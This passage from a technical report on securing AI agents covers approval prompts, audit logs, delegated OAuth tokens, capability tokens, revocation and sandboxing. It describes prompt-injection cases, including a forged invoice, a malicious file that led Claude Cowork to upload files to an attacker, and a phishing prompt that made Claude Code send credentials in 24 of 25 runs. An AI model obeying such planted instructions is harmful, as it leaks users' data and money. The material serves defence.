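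Asking the user to approve groups of operations reduces the number of prompts. MiniScope lets the user allow a scope once, for the current session or permanently, or refuse it. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail use, in which users had to confirm 18 to 60 per cent of requests, depending on how cautious they were. A simulated security-conscious user saw a quarter as many prompts as when deciding on each operation separately. Simulated users do not get tired, so the experiment measured how often prompts appear but not how carefully people read them.

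Another way to reduce prompts is to ask a person only in doubtful cases. Shi and colleagues propose dividing the trust in an agent's current information and plan by the risk of the action. The system runs the call if the result is above an upper threshold, refuses it if the result is below a lower one, and asks a person otherwise. The difficulty is measuring trust reliably.

Surapani and colleagues consider an approval prompt that only asks "Allow this action?" inadequate. They want the prompt to show the operation, its target and arguments, the kind of data involved, the sources that influenced the call and the authority behind it. For the forged invoice, it could show that the account number came from an email and differs from the one in the register. The employee could then refuse, correct the account or approve the payment once. A fixed rule should block some calls without asking the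 employee.

### Decision logs

A log of decisions lets the company investigate a wrong payment and check whether its rules refuse legitimate ones. Besides the exact parameters of each call, the NSA recommends recording the identities involved and, where feasible, a cryptographic hash of the result. Surapani and colleagues add the user's original task, the chain of delegation, the rule that decided, any human approval and the sources of the arguments. A record of the refused payment could look like this:

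```json
{
  "time": "2026-12-01T10:00:03Z",
  "task": "Pay invoice 2026-311",
  "employee": "employee-27",
  "delegation": ["employee-27", "invoice-orchestrator"],
  "call": {
    "name": "pay_invoice",
    "arguments": {
      "supplier": "S-1042",
      "invoice": "2026-311",
      "account": "EXAMPLE-9999",
      "amount": 1840.00,
      "currency": "EUR"
    }
  },
  "argument_sources": { "account": "emailed invoice" },
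  "decision": "deny",
  "rule": "account-matches-register",
  "approval": null,
  "result_hash": null,
  "previous_record_hash": "<hash>"
}
```

The last field in each record is a hash of the previous record, which makes tampering visible. Anyone who changes an old record must also recalculate the hash in every later one. The company should store the latest hash where neither the agent nor the gateway can change it, because an attacker who controls the whole log could otherwise recalculate all the hashes and hide the change.

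In a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata, which Surapani and colleagues cite, only 28 per cent of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible human across all their systems. Amazon's Bedrock Agents platform, for example, checks permissions for every call and records it, but the record identifies the agent's service role, not the employee who gave the agent the task.

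A complete log contains bank details, personal data and perhaps the text of confidential documents, which makes it a target for attackers. The company should redact or encrypt sensitive fields, restrict who can read them and delete records it no longer needs. It should never log access tokens in full, because a thief could use any that had not expired.

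## Passing limited authority from one agent to another

Deciding whether to allow a call becomes harder when several programs stand between the employee and the tool. The orchestrator may hand part of a task to a sub-agent, which calls a tool server, which calls an outside service. Each program has its own permissions as well as those it received with the task, and an attacker benefits when a program uses the wrong ones.

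### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a slightly altered true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write files in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked the compiler's permission instead of the user's, so the compiler overwrote the billing records.

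The compiler had two sources of authority, its own permission and the user's, and no way to specify to the operating system which to use for each file. Tymshare added a system call for choosing between them, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy's solution was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and grants access to it. A user would pass the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user without access to the billing file could not pass a capability for it.

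In the invoice example, the orchestrator is the deputy because it can make payments and the forger cannot. The orchestrator receives the account number as plain text. A capability would replace that number with a reference that only the supplier register can issue. The forger could still write any number on the invoice, but the payments server would not accept it as a reference.

### An MCP server that acts for a client

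An MCP server can become a confused deputy when it connects agents to another company's service. Suppose the orchestrator reaches an online accounting service through such a server. The accounting service knows the MCP server by a single client identifier, whichever agent is behind it. Model Context Protocol describes how an attacker can exploit this if the server also allows open registration:

1. An employee connects the orchestrator and approves access. The accounting service stores a cookie in the employee's browser that records consent for the MCP server.
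2. The attacker registers a client of their own with the MCP server and sends the employee a link that starts a sign-in for it.
3. The employee opens the link. The accounting service finds the cookie and skips its consent page.
4. The MCP server sends an authorisation code to the attacker's address, and the attacker exchanges it for an access token.

The employee consented to the MCP server but not to the attacker's client, so the server must keep its own list of the clients each user has approved and check it before contacting the accounting service. For a new client, the server must show a consent page with the client's name, the permissions requested and the redirect address. In the attack, the employee would see an unfamiliar client and could refuse. This protection depends on the employee reading the page, and it does not help if an approved client later follows an injected instruction.

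### Why servers must not forward access tokens

The MCP server also needs a credential for the accounting service. The Model Context Protocol specification requires the server to obtain a separate access token for any service it calls. It forbids forwarding the orchestrator's access token, although that would be the simplest design.

Forwarding the access token would undermine audience binding, because the accounting service would have to accept tokens meant for a different server. An agent could then skip the MCP server and its rate limits by calling the accounting service directly. The accounting service's logs might also attribute the MCP server's requests to the orchestrator, which would complicate an investigation. If a server forwarded tokens without checking them, someone with a stolen token could use that server to extract data.

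### Token exchange

A program that needs a new access token does not have to send the employee through another sign-in. In *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Jones, Nadalin and colleagues define a way to trade one access token for another, published as RFC 8693. Suppose the orchestrator sends an invoice to its sub-agent with an access token for that sub-agent, which then needs to look up the supplier. The sub-agent sends the authorisation server the access token it received, a credential that identifies itself, the address of the supplier register and the scope it wants. The new access token could contain:

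```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example",
  "aud": "https://suppliers.example/mcp",
  "sub": "employee-27",
  "scope": "suppliers:read",
  "exp": 1785310060,
  "act": {
    "sub": "invoice-reader",
    "act": { "sub": "invoice-orchestrator" }
  }
}
```

The outer `act` field names the sub-agent now acting for the employee, and the inner one records that the request came through the orchestrator. RFC 8693 calls this delegation. The RFC also allows impersonation, in which the access token names only the employee and the register cannot detect that an agent is involved. Delegation suits agents better because it lets the register give an employee's agent fewer rights than the employee.

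The standard has several gaps. It permits a narrower access token but does not require one, so the authorisation server's own policy must enforce the narrowing. The register may base its decision on the employee and the current agent, but must treat earlier agents in the chain as information only. *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)* points out that the nested steps are not individually signed, so an attacker with two genuine access tokens may be able to combine their steps into a chain that never occurred. The draft standard *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) adds that existing specifications do not represent delegated agents consistently.

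### Enterprise-Managed Authorization

Token exchange is also the basis of an MCP extension for companies whose employees use many tool servers. Without it, each employee has to connect and approve every server separately. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* moves the decision to the company's identity provider, the service through which employees sign in to their work applications:

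1. The employee signs in to the MCP client through the identity provider, which gives the client an identity token.
2. The client asks the identity provider to exchange this for a grant addressed to the tool server's authorisation server.
3. The identity provider checks company policy, such as the employee's group and role, and signs the grant only if the policy allows access.
4. The client presents the grant to the tool server's authorisation server and receives an access token.

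The employee sees no consent page for the individual server. The Model Context Protocol blog post *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (2026) declared the extension stable on 18 June. Okta was the first identity provider to support it. Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Visual Studio Code also support it, and the first tool servers included those of Asana, Atlassian, Figma and Linear. Central policy prevents employees from connecting personal accounts by mistake, but an overly broad rule gives every employee in the group access at once.

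*Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026), the draft standard behind the extension, says that the tool server's authorisation server may grant fewer scopes than the identity provider approved, or none. A client cannot reuse a grant at a different company's authorisation server, so each further step needs a new one. The draft lets a grant name an acting agent but leaves the rules for verifying that agent to later extensions. The extension therefore determines which employees and applications can reach a server, but not yet how much authority an orchestrator may pass to a sub-agent.

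### Tokens that can only be narrowed

With token exchange, an agent has to contact the authorisation server whenever it delegates. Some capability tokens instead let the agent make a more limited version of its own token and pass it directly to another agent. *Vouchsafe* (2026) describes two established formats for such tokens, macaroons and Biscuit.

A macaroon is a list of restrictions protected by a chain of message authentication codes. The payments server starts with a secret key *k* and an identifier *id*, and each holder can add a restriction *c*:

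*s*₀ = MAC(*k*, *id*), *s*₁ = MAC(*s*₀, *c*₁), *s*₂ = MAC(*s*₁, *c*₂)

The orchestrator might receive *s*₁ with the restriction "supplier S-1042 only". It adds "expires at 10:15", computes *s*₂ and gives the sub-agent the identifier, both restrictions and *s*₂. To remove the time limit, the sub-agent would need *s*₁, which it cannot work out from *s*₂. The payments server recomputes the chain from the secret key *k* and checks that the call satisfies every restriction. Any server that verifies a macaroon this way needs *k*. Biscuit uses public-key signatures instead, so a server can verify a token without a key that could create one.

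A program can also combine narrowing with token exchange. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes a broker, about 160 lines of Python, that issues a narrower, short-lived token for each step and ties it to the receiving agent's identity. In the researchers' four test scenarios, the broker blocked a confused deputy, a stolen token, an attempt to gain extra permissions and a compromised sub-agent. The default agent software let all four through. The researchers built the scenarios around the broker's design, so the results show that it works as intended but give little evidence about other attacks.

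### The narrowing rule with three agents

Let *P* be an agent's permissions, *e* its expiry time, *b* its budget and *u* the part of that budget it has already spent or passed on. A child may receive authority from a parent only if

*P*(child) ⊆ *P*(parent), *e*(child) ≤ *e*(parent) and *b*(child) ≤ *b*(parent) − *u*(parent).

Suppose the orchestrator has to pay a batch of invoices. It hands those of one supplier to a supplier agent, which hands invoice 2026-311 to a payment agent. Each asks for the authority it thinks it needs, and the company's software calculates what it gets:

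| Limit | Orchestrator | Supplier agent requests | Supplier agent receives | Payment agent requests | Payment agent receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | Read, look up, pay | Read, pay, edit register | Read, pay | Pay | Pay |
| Suppliers | S-1042, S-1043, S-1050 | S-1042 | S-1042 | S-1042, S-1043 | S-1042 |
| Expiry | 10:30 | 10:15 | 10:15 | 10:20 | 10:15 |
| Budget | €5,000 | €3,000 | €3,000 | €1,840 | €1,840 |

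An attacker who takes over the payment agent can spend at most 1,840 euros, on payments recorded for supplier S-1042, before 10:15. The rule does not ensure that the money reaches the right account, so the payments server still has to check the account against the register.

Subtracting *u* matters because a parent can have several children. After delegating 1,840 euros, the supplier agent has 1,160 left. If the software only compared each child's budget with the parent's original 3,000, the supplier agent could give 3,000 euros to each of five children, and together they could spend 15,000.

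### Bounded Agents

Muruaga's *Bounded Agents*, published in August 2026, applies this kind of narrowing to a whole session. The gateway holds a signed record of the session's permissions, called an envelope, which the model cannot edit. The envelope binds the task and each agent's identity to the permitted resources, action types and classes of data. It also lists forbidden combinations of actions and sets budgets for the depth of delegation, irreversible actions, potential damage and computing cost, among others. When an agent delegates to a sub-agent, the gateway keeps only the permissions that both the parent's envelope and the sub-agent's role allow. Forbidden combinations accumulate, so any that apply to the parent also apply to the sub-agent.

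The gateway makes six checks before each action:

- **Identity:** the caller is a known member of the delegation chain.
- **Scope:** the action is permitted, fits the remaining budget and does not complete a forbidden combination.
- **Context:** the request belongs to this task and the current version of the policy.
- **Approval:** a high-impact action has a single-use approval for exactly these arguments.
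- **Evidence:** the gateway can write to the audit log. If it cannot, it refuses the action.
- **Intent:** the action fits the task declared at the start.

Muruaga proves that an agent can do no more damage than its parent could, provided that each child's budget counts what the agents above it have already used. The possible damage can stay the same from parent to child, however, if every agent passes on all its authority.

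To test delegation, Muruaga wrote 99 scenarios with chains of two to eight steps. The gateway correctly allowed 23 and refused the other 76. Muruaga also designed a suite of attacks, including 24 variants that aimed at a forbidden outcome. The gateway blocked 23 of these. The remaining one read data in one session and sent it in another, which the gateway cannot detect because it starts a new history for each session.

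The public benchmarks tested the gateway's rules more than its delegation. In the AgentDojo test described earlier, the success rate of destructive attacks such as deleting files fell from 38.6 to 4.0 per cent. Most of the 18 attacks that still succeeded used the same type of action as the user's task. On InjecAgent, a collection of 1,054 simulated injection attacks, the gateway blocked all 544 attempts to steal data but let through 60.4 per cent of the attacks that did harm with a single permitted action. When Muruaga removed one forbidden combination from the policy, 39.9 per cent of the attempts to steal data succeeded.

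The gateway also blocked legitimate work. Across 949 AgentDojo cases with Claude Sonnet 4.6, task completion fell by 13.9 percentage points when the gateway refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person approved those actions. On the banking tasks, completion fell from 68.8 per cent to 50.0 per cent with refusal and to 58.8 per cent with simulated approval. All the tests were synthetic, and Muruaga reports no data from a working deployment.

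### AgentCap

Muruaga's gateway does not check whether a permitted payment has the right recipient. Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, include such a check in the decision to issue a capability token. Their system, AgentCap, issues a new token for each approved request. Adapted from their banking example, a policy for the invoice payment might be:

```text
grant pay_invoice {
  action: write
  resource: "payments/invoices"
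  intent: [pay_invoice]
  trust: >= 0.8
  requires: [look_up_supplier]
  ttl: 30s
  budget: 1
  bound_params: [account]
}
```

The token lasts 30 seconds and permits one call. Before issuing it, AgentCap checks that the orchestrator has declared a permitted purpose and already holds a valid token for the supplier lookup. The `bound_params` line protects the account number. If the number appears only in untrusted text, such as an emailed invoice, AgentCap refuses the request. If it also appears in a trusted source, such as the user's instruction or the supplier register, the payment can go ahead.

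AgentCap's signed token specifies the agent, session, action, resource, declared purpose, expiry and budget. A separate gateway verifies the signature and checks that the token is being used by the right agent for the right action, has budget left and has not been revoked. An agent can delegate the token only within the same session. The child token covers the same action and resource, has no more time or budget than its parent, and allows fewer further delegations. AgentCap's published rule compares the child's budget with the parent's but does not mention subtracting the budget given to other children.

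AgentCap also gives each agent a trust score, which starts at 0.8. A refused request multiplies the score by 0.7, and a normal result raises it by 1 per cent of the difference between the score and 1. Under the payment policy above, one refusal would lower the score to 0.56, and the orchestrator would need 79 normal results before it could pay again. This slows an attacker probing for weaknesses, but it would also stop a faulty agent from paying after a single accidental error.

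Suresh and Gao tested two OpenAI models on AgentDojo and InjecAgent, with these results in per cent:

| Benchmark | Model | Attacks succeeding: no defence | AgentCap | Tasks completed under attack: no defence | AgentCap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 45.63 | 5.09 | 73.61 | 74.88 |
| AgentDojo | GPT-5.4 | 33.23 | 0.00 | 75.68 | 75.04 |
| InjecAgent | GPT-4o | 23.24 | 8.63 | 74.10 | 69.92 |
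| InjecAgent | GPT-5.4 | 11.95 | 0.00 | 72.96 | 69.92 |

When there was no attack, AgentCap reduced task completion by 2.0 to 7.2 percentage points. Some of the remaining attacks only tried to make the model write a particular answer, which a check on tool calls cannot prevent. Others used an argument or a source of text that the policy had failed to mark.

The researchers wrote the AgentDojo policies from the tool descriptions and the benchmark's own user tasks, then left them unchanged during the tests. A company would not know its employees' requests this precisely in advance, so its policies might block more legitimate work. Each result comes from a single run, and no attacker adapted to the defence.

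The evidence on delegation in AgentCap, like the evidence for *Bounded Agents*, comes from controlled scenarios. AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to expand delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session, and allowed the legitimate operations in the tests. Neither study measures how often real teams of agents would need authority that the narrowing rule denies them.

### When an agent needs more authority

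A sub-agent with narrow permissions will sometimes reach a step it cannot perform. For example, it may find that a supplier has a new bank account but lack permission to edit the supplier register. Under A2A, it can pause its task in a state called "authorisation required". The orchestrator can pause its own task in the same way to pass the request up to the employee. A2A does not define what an approval covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it.

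AGNTCY proposes to fill this gap with task-based access control. Administrators can already write rules that allow a tool, forbid it or require a person's approval, and the system applies them at every call. The part that is still a proposal would tie an approval to one task. In the example, the employee would see the original job and the exact change to the register. If the employee approved, an issuer would create a credential for that change, that sub-agent and that task. The credential would expire when the task ended.

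AGNTCY lists three pieces that do not exist yet. A2A messages need a standard field naming the requested operation, because a receiving agent currently has to infer it from free text. Software has to connect the approval rules to A2A's paused state, and the credential needs a format that tool servers can check. Declaring an operation must only narrow the caller's existing permissions, since an attacker could otherwise gain authority by declaring one.

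The proposal makes an approval precise, but the approval can still be wrong. A forged invoice is a common reason for a supplier's account to appear to change, so the employee would need to confirm the new number with the supplier before approving.

### Revocation

When an employee cancels a task or an administrator discovers that an attacker controls a sub-agent, the simplest way to withdraw the agent's authority is to stop renewing its token. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) suggests tokens that last about five minutes. If an administrator stops renewal at a random moment, a compromised agent keeps its access for another two and a half minutes on average and five at most. However, each agent has to renew its token twelve times an hour, and an outage at the issuer soon stops every agent.

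Token exchange can lengthen the delay. Jones and colleagues note that the new access token is not tightly linked to the old one, so revoking the old token does not automatically revoke the new one. An agent could exchange a five-minute access token just before it expires and receive one that lasts another five minutes. The narrowing rule prevents this by requiring the new token to expire no later than the old one.

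An administrator can withdraw a whole branch of delegated authority if each token carries a reference to its parent and the tool server checks every token up to the original grant. Revoking the supplier agent's token then makes the payment agent's token fail too, while the orchestrator's other sub-agents continue to work. The delay before each call grows with the length of the chain, especially if every check needs a network request. AgentCap checks revocation at every level and took a median of 0.15 milliseconds for a three-level chain, which is too short to include queries to a remote server.

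Revoking access at the identity provider may not end it immediately, although the documentation for Enterprise-Managed Authorization describes such revocation as taking effect immediately across all clients. The identity provider can refuse new grants at once, but it did not issue the access tokens already in use. In an example from the draft by Parecki and colleagues, the grant lasts 1,000 seconds and the access token lasts 86,400 seconds (24 hours). A client that redeemed its grant just before it expired could keep access until a little over 24 hours after the grant was issued, unless the tool server's authorisation server also revoked the access token. The draft does not recommend these values, so a company should ask each vendor how long its access tokens last.

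A server that checks the current policy on every call can refuse the next call as soon as the policy changes. The extra lookup is worthwhile for payments, while short-lived credentials may be enough for reading invoices. Neither method can recall a payment the bank has already completed.

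## Running agents and tools in a sandbox

Permission rules and access tokens control the requests that reach a gateway or a server. A program can also open files and network connections directly on the machine where it runs, and no gateway checks those actions. A sandbox limits these direct actions, whether the program is malicious, faulty or following an injected instruction.

### What a sandbox has to confine

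Suppose the invoice-reading sub-agent runs on an employee's laptop. Three kinds of program could do damage there:

- Code and commands that the model writes, such as a script that totals a folder of invoices. Often nobody reviews them before they run.
- Local tool servers, such as a program that converts PDF invoices to text. The converter could be malicious, or a malformed invoice could exploit a bug in it.
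- The process that runs the agent loop. It holds the conversation and often access tokens, and its built-in tools can read and change files.

An operating system normally gives a new program all the rights of the account that started it. An MCP client starts a local tool server as a subprocess, so the PDF converter can read the employee's documents, browser data and login keys, even though it needs only the invoices. An agent's own sandbox may not prevent this. According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, the built-in sandbox covers only shell commands, and local MCP servers run outside it with the user's full access.

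### Five kinds of boundary

An operating system's kernel is the core program that controls the hardware. Other programs open files or send data by making system calls to the kernel. Sandboxes differ mainly in how much of the host's kernel a confined program can reach.

Operating-system rules are the lightest method. On Linux, seccomp limits which system calls a program may make, while AppArmor and SELinux limit which files and other resources it may use. On Windows, an AppContainer limits an application to the kinds of access it has declared. The NSA recommends these mechanisms for isolating each tool. The confined program still uses the host's kernel, so a bug in a permitted system call could give an attacker control of the whole machine. A rule that is too permissive exposes the resources it covers even if there is no bug.

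A container gives a program its own view of the file system, the running processes and the network, but shares the host's kernel. Digital Applied (2026) points out that a kernel vulnerability can therefore expose the entire host. Anthropic also warns that giving a program access to the control socket of Docker, a common container system, effectively gives it access to the host.

gVisor puts a second kernel between the program and the host. This kernel is an ordinary program that handles most system calls itself and makes only a limited set of calls to the host. An attacker who exploits a bug in gVisor gains control of that program, and usually needs a second flaw to get past the restrictions around it. Perot and Chen (2026), in *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, run three different agents in separate gVisor sandboxes, with the language models and the chat server that connects them in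 sandboxes of their own.

A small virtual machine, such as those Amazon's Firecracker creates, runs its own kernel, and the processor's virtualisation features keep its memory separate from the host's. To reach the host, an attacker who takes over that kernel still has to find a flaw in the processor or in the software that runs the virtual machine. Firecracker simulates only a few devices for the virtual machine, which leaves less code to attack.

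WebAssembly is a portable format for compiled programs. A WebAssembly module has its own block of memory and cannot make system calls. The only outside functions it can call are those provided by the runtime, the program that runs it. A PDF converter might receive one function for reading an invoice and another for returning the text. A bug in the runtime could let the module reach everything the runtime can reach, so a cautious operator puts the runtime in a second sandbox. Developers also have to compile their software for WebAssembly, which makes it poorly suited to an agent that runs whatever command-line programs it finds.

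### What the boundaries cost

HexDocs' *Secure Deployment*, a copy of Anthropic's deployment guide, rates the performance overhead of operating-system rules as very low, of Docker containers as low and of gVisor as medium to high. These are ratings, not measurements, and the overhead depends on the workload. gVisor slows programs that make many system calls, such as those that open thousands of small files, much more than programs that mainly calculate.

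A virtual machine has to start a kernel and reserve memory before it can run a program. Amazon designed Firecracker to do this within 125 milliseconds, with about 5 megabytes of memory beyond what the virtual machine itself uses. A compiled WebAssembly module can start in less than a millisecond, but it usually runs somewhat slower than the same program compiled directly for the processor.

For a hosted agent, preparing the workspace can take longer than starting the sandbox. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service that at first ran each agent loop inside a container. Every session waited for the service to start the container and copy in the code, even if the agent never used them. Anthropic then moved the loop outside and started a container only when the agent needed one. The median time to the model's first output fell by about 60 per cent, and the 95th-percentile time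 fell by more than 90 per cent. Part of the gain comes from sessions that no longer start a container, so these figures do not measure how long a container takes to start.

### Restricting one tool server

An MCP client can start a local tool server inside a container by running a command like this one in place of the server itself:

```sh
docker run --rm -i \
  --user 1000:1000 --cap-drop ALL \
  --read-only \
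  --mount type=bind,src=/srv/invoices,dst=/invoices,readonly \
  --network none \
  --cpus 1 --memory 512m --pids-limit 64 \
  invoice-converter
```

The `-i` option keeps standard input open, so the client and the server can exchange messages as before. The second line runs the converter as a user without administrator privileges. The next two lines stop it from changing its own files and let it read a single folder from the host. `--network none` removes all network access, which a PDF converter does not need.

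The last group of options protects the rest of the machine from a broken or hostile program. The converter can use at most one processor core, 512 megabytes of memory and 64 processes or threads. If it exceeds the memory limit, the kernel stops it before it can starve other programs of memory. The processor limit does not stop an endless loop, so the client also needs a time limit for each call. None of these options caps what the agent spends on model use, which needs a separate budget.

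### Filtering outgoing traffic

Many tools need the network. A common solution is to block all direct connections and let the program reach only a proxy, a server outside the sandbox that forwards permitted traffic. In Claude Code's Linux sandbox, a command runs in a separate network environment with no connection of its own. The proxy checks the requested host name against a list of allowed domains. If the name is on the list, the proxy also looks up its network address and refuses addresses that belong to the user's own machine or to a cloud provider's internal credential service. Programs that cannot use a proxy, including most database clients, cannot connect even to allowed hosts.

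By default this proxy does not decrypt traffic, so it relies on the host name that the program supplies. Anthropic warns that a program may be able to disguise its real destination and, where this matters, suggests a proxy that decrypts and inspects traffic.

Even an accurate check of the destination may not be enough. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports a flaw that outside researchers found in Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work. Cowork had to be able to reach Anthropic's own interface, which also accepts file uploads. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an attacker's access key. The agent followed the instructions and used the key to upload other files from the folder to the attacker's account. The proxy allowed this because the destination was on its list. Anthropic fixed the flaw with a proxy that accepts only the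 credential issued to that session. The company now treats allowing a domain as granting access to every function available there. If the invoice agent were allowed to reach a general file-sharing site, it could similarly upload files to an attacker's account.

### Why file and network limits need each other

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* argues that a sandbox must limit both file access and network access. If a program can read login keys and connect to any server, it can send the keys to an attacker. If it has no network access but can write anywhere, it can change a start-up file or another program that later runs outside the sandbox with full network access. Claude Code therefore blocks sandboxed commands from changing certain files, even inside the project folder, including its own settings and scripts that run automatically.

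By default, sandboxed commands in Claude Code can write only to the project folder and a few other places, but they can read most of the computer, including files that hold credentials. Users have to list the files they want to protect. A sample profile in the *Permissions* documentation for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, sets both file and domain rules. It allows changes to a project but blocks access to files ending in `.env`, which often hold passwords.

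In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher sent an employee a phishing email with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Along with routine set-up steps, the prompt included an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 repeated runs. A classifier that looks for departures from the user's wishes could not detect the attack, because the instruction came from the user. Blocking access to the credentials file or to the outside address would have prevented the loss.

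A sandbox does not hide data from the model's provider. Anthropic notes that the files Claude reads still go to whichever service runs the model.

### Keeping credentials outside

A program cannot leak a credential that never enters its sandbox. According to VentureBeat's *Claude agents can finally connect to enterprise APIs without leaking credentials*, most MCP deployments still pass credentials through the agent. The alternative is to keep them in a proxy or in a vault that only the proxy can read.

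In the invoice example, the payment code needs a key for the bank's interface. With a credential proxy, a payment would work as follows:

1. The code sends its request with a placeholder where the key should be.
2. The proxy checks that the request is going to the bank.
3. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key and forwards the request.
4. The bank's reply returns to the code, which never sees the key.

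Claude Code can do this for credentials that the user chooses to mask. The proxy has to decrypt each request to replace the placeholder, so the user must turn on decryption. On macOS, Claude Code cannot mask a credential file and blocks access to it instead.

Anthropic's hosted agent service keeps the access tokens for MCP servers in a vault. The agent calls tools through a proxy using a credential tied to its session, and the proxy fetches the real access token. Claude Code on the web uses a similar proxy for Git, which also checks the agent's attempted actions, for instance that it pushes changes only to the branch the user has configured.

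Checking only the destination is not enough, because hostile code can misuse a credential without seeing it, for example to pay the wrong account.

### Anthropic's sandboxes

Anthropic uses a different boundary for each of its three main agent products:

| Product | Boundary | What code in the sandbox can change |
|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | gVisor container on Anthropic's servers | Temporary files for one session |
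| Claude Code | Operating-system rules on the user's computer | The project folder and a few other permitted places |
| Claude Cowork | Virtual machine on the user's computer | Folders that the user has shared with it |

Claude Code's sandbox uses Seatbelt, which is built into macOS, or a program called bubblewrap on Linux. On Windows, it runs only inside Microsoft's Linux environment. The sandbox is off by default. Once a user turns it on, Claude Code can run sandboxed commands without asking about each one, and in Anthropic's internal use this cut permission prompts by 84 per cent. The company had found that users approved about 93 per cent of prompts. The 84 per cent figure does not measure how many harmful actions the sandbox stopped.

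Two default settings weaken the sandbox. If it cannot start, for example because bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it. If a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may ask to run it again outside. An administrator can turn off both settings. To confine tool servers and file tools too, the user has to run all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine.

A sandbox also has to be in place before any untrusted material takes effect. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws that let Claude Code run code from a downloaded project before the user had agreed to trust the folder. Claude Code now waits until the user agrees before it reads a project's settings.

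Cowork's users are less likely to understand shell commands, so Anthropic chose a boundary that does not depend on their judgement. Users can share a folder for reading only, for reading and writing, or for reading and writing without deletion. Anthropic first ran the whole agent inside the virtual machine, but the product was unusable whenever the machine failed to start. The agent loop now runs outside the machine, and only code execution stays inside. Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out, partly because some need to work with other programs on the computer. The company treats them like any other software the user installs and leaves administrators to decide which ones to allow.

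Stronger isolation can make monitoring harder. Companies' security software cannot monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine, and administrators have to collect its event logs afterwards. Anthropic also reports that established components such as gVisor, seccomp and the virtual machine software were reliable, while the proxy Anthropic wrote failed.

### OpenAI's sandbox for Codex

Codex applies its sandbox automatically in the default permissions mode. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox* documentation, the sandbox covers every command that Codex starts and every program those commands start. Codex can read most files but can write only in the project folder, and network access is off by default. The sandbox uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux.

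Windows had no suitable equivalent. Until OpenAI built its own, Windows users had to approve nearly every command or give Codex full access. Wiesen, in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, explains why three existing features did not fit:

- AppContainer suits applications that know in advance what they need, while a coding agent may run almost any developer tool.
- Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine, would separate Codex from the user's real files and tools, and home editions of Windows do not include it.
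- Integrity labels, which stop less trusted programs from changing more trusted files, would have opened the project folder to every low-trust program on the computer.

OpenAI's first Windows sandbox prototype needed no administrator rights. It tried to block network access by changing settings that most developer tools use, but a program could ignore those settings and connect directly. Windows Firewall could block such connections, but it could not target only the sandboxed commands while they ran under the user's own account.

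The final design creates two extra Windows accounts and runs Codex's commands under them. A firewall rule blocks all outgoing traffic from one of the accounts. Windows checks each file write against both the account's permissions and a short list of identities, including one made for the sandbox. That identity can write to the project folder but not to protected parts of it. The user needs administrator rights once, during set-up.

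OpenAI says the sandbox reduces approval fatigue, but it has published no figure to compare with Anthropic's. When a command needs to go beyond the sandbox, a second agent can review it and approve low-risk actions without asking the user. OpenAI (2026) uses this feature for its own staff, along with a network policy that allows expected domains, blocks certain others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. It keeps staff credentials in the operating system's protected store.

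OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends that companies building their own agents use isolated computers, such as virtual machines, with separate ones for users or jobs that must not share data.

### IsolateGPT

The boundaries above protect the computer from a tool, but one tool can still influence another through the model's context. The malicious server that obtained a user's WhatsApp messages worked this way. *IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, is an early design that addresses this problem.

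IsolateGPT runs each app in a separate process with its own instance of the language model and its own memory. A central program, the hub, receives the user's request and decides which app should handle it. Suppose the invoice app needs a file from a cloud storage app:

1. The invoice app asks the hub for the function it needs. It does not know which storage app is installed.
2. The hub replies with the format that the request and the answer must follow.
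3. The invoice app sends its request, and ordinary software checks the format.
4. The hub asks the user for permission. It adds a warning if the request does not fit the plan it made from the user's original instruction.
5. The storage app handles the request, and its answer returns through the hub after another permission check.

In IsolateGPT, users can save their permission choices so they aren't asked every time. The programs that pass messages contain no language model, so they will not follow injected instructions to skip a step. In one demonstration, a malicious taxi app told the model to add 10 dollars to a competitor's fare. The attack worked when both apps shared a model, but failed in IsolateGPT because the instruction never reached the competitor's model.

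Wu and colleagues ran 1,598 attacks in which apps tried to control one another or steal data. Without isolation, 20.2 per cent succeeded. With IsolateGPT, an attack could succeed only if the user approved it, and 7.6 per cent led to a permission request, always with a warning. The researchers did not test how many people would heed the warnings. IsolateGPT also does not protect an app from instructions in its own data, so a forged invoice could still mislead the invoice app.

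IsolateGPT completed tasks as accurately as the shared system, but took longer because the hub and each app had to make their own plans. For 75.73 per cent of the test requests, the extra time was under 30 per cent. The averages show that most of the delay came from requests involving several apps:

| Type of request | Shared system | IsolateGPT | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No app | 19.5 s | 21.4 s | 10% |
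| One app | 32.0 s | 39.2 s | 22% |
| Several apps that work together | 24.7 s | 49.3 s | 99% |
| Several apps in one request | 30.3 s | 65.3 s | 116% |

In a sample of one tenth of the requests, IsolateGPT cost 1.85 times as much to run. The tests used GPT-4 and started each app afresh, so a current system that keeps its apps running could be faster and cheaper. The tests also granted every permission automatically, so the results leave out the time a person would need to answer permission requests.

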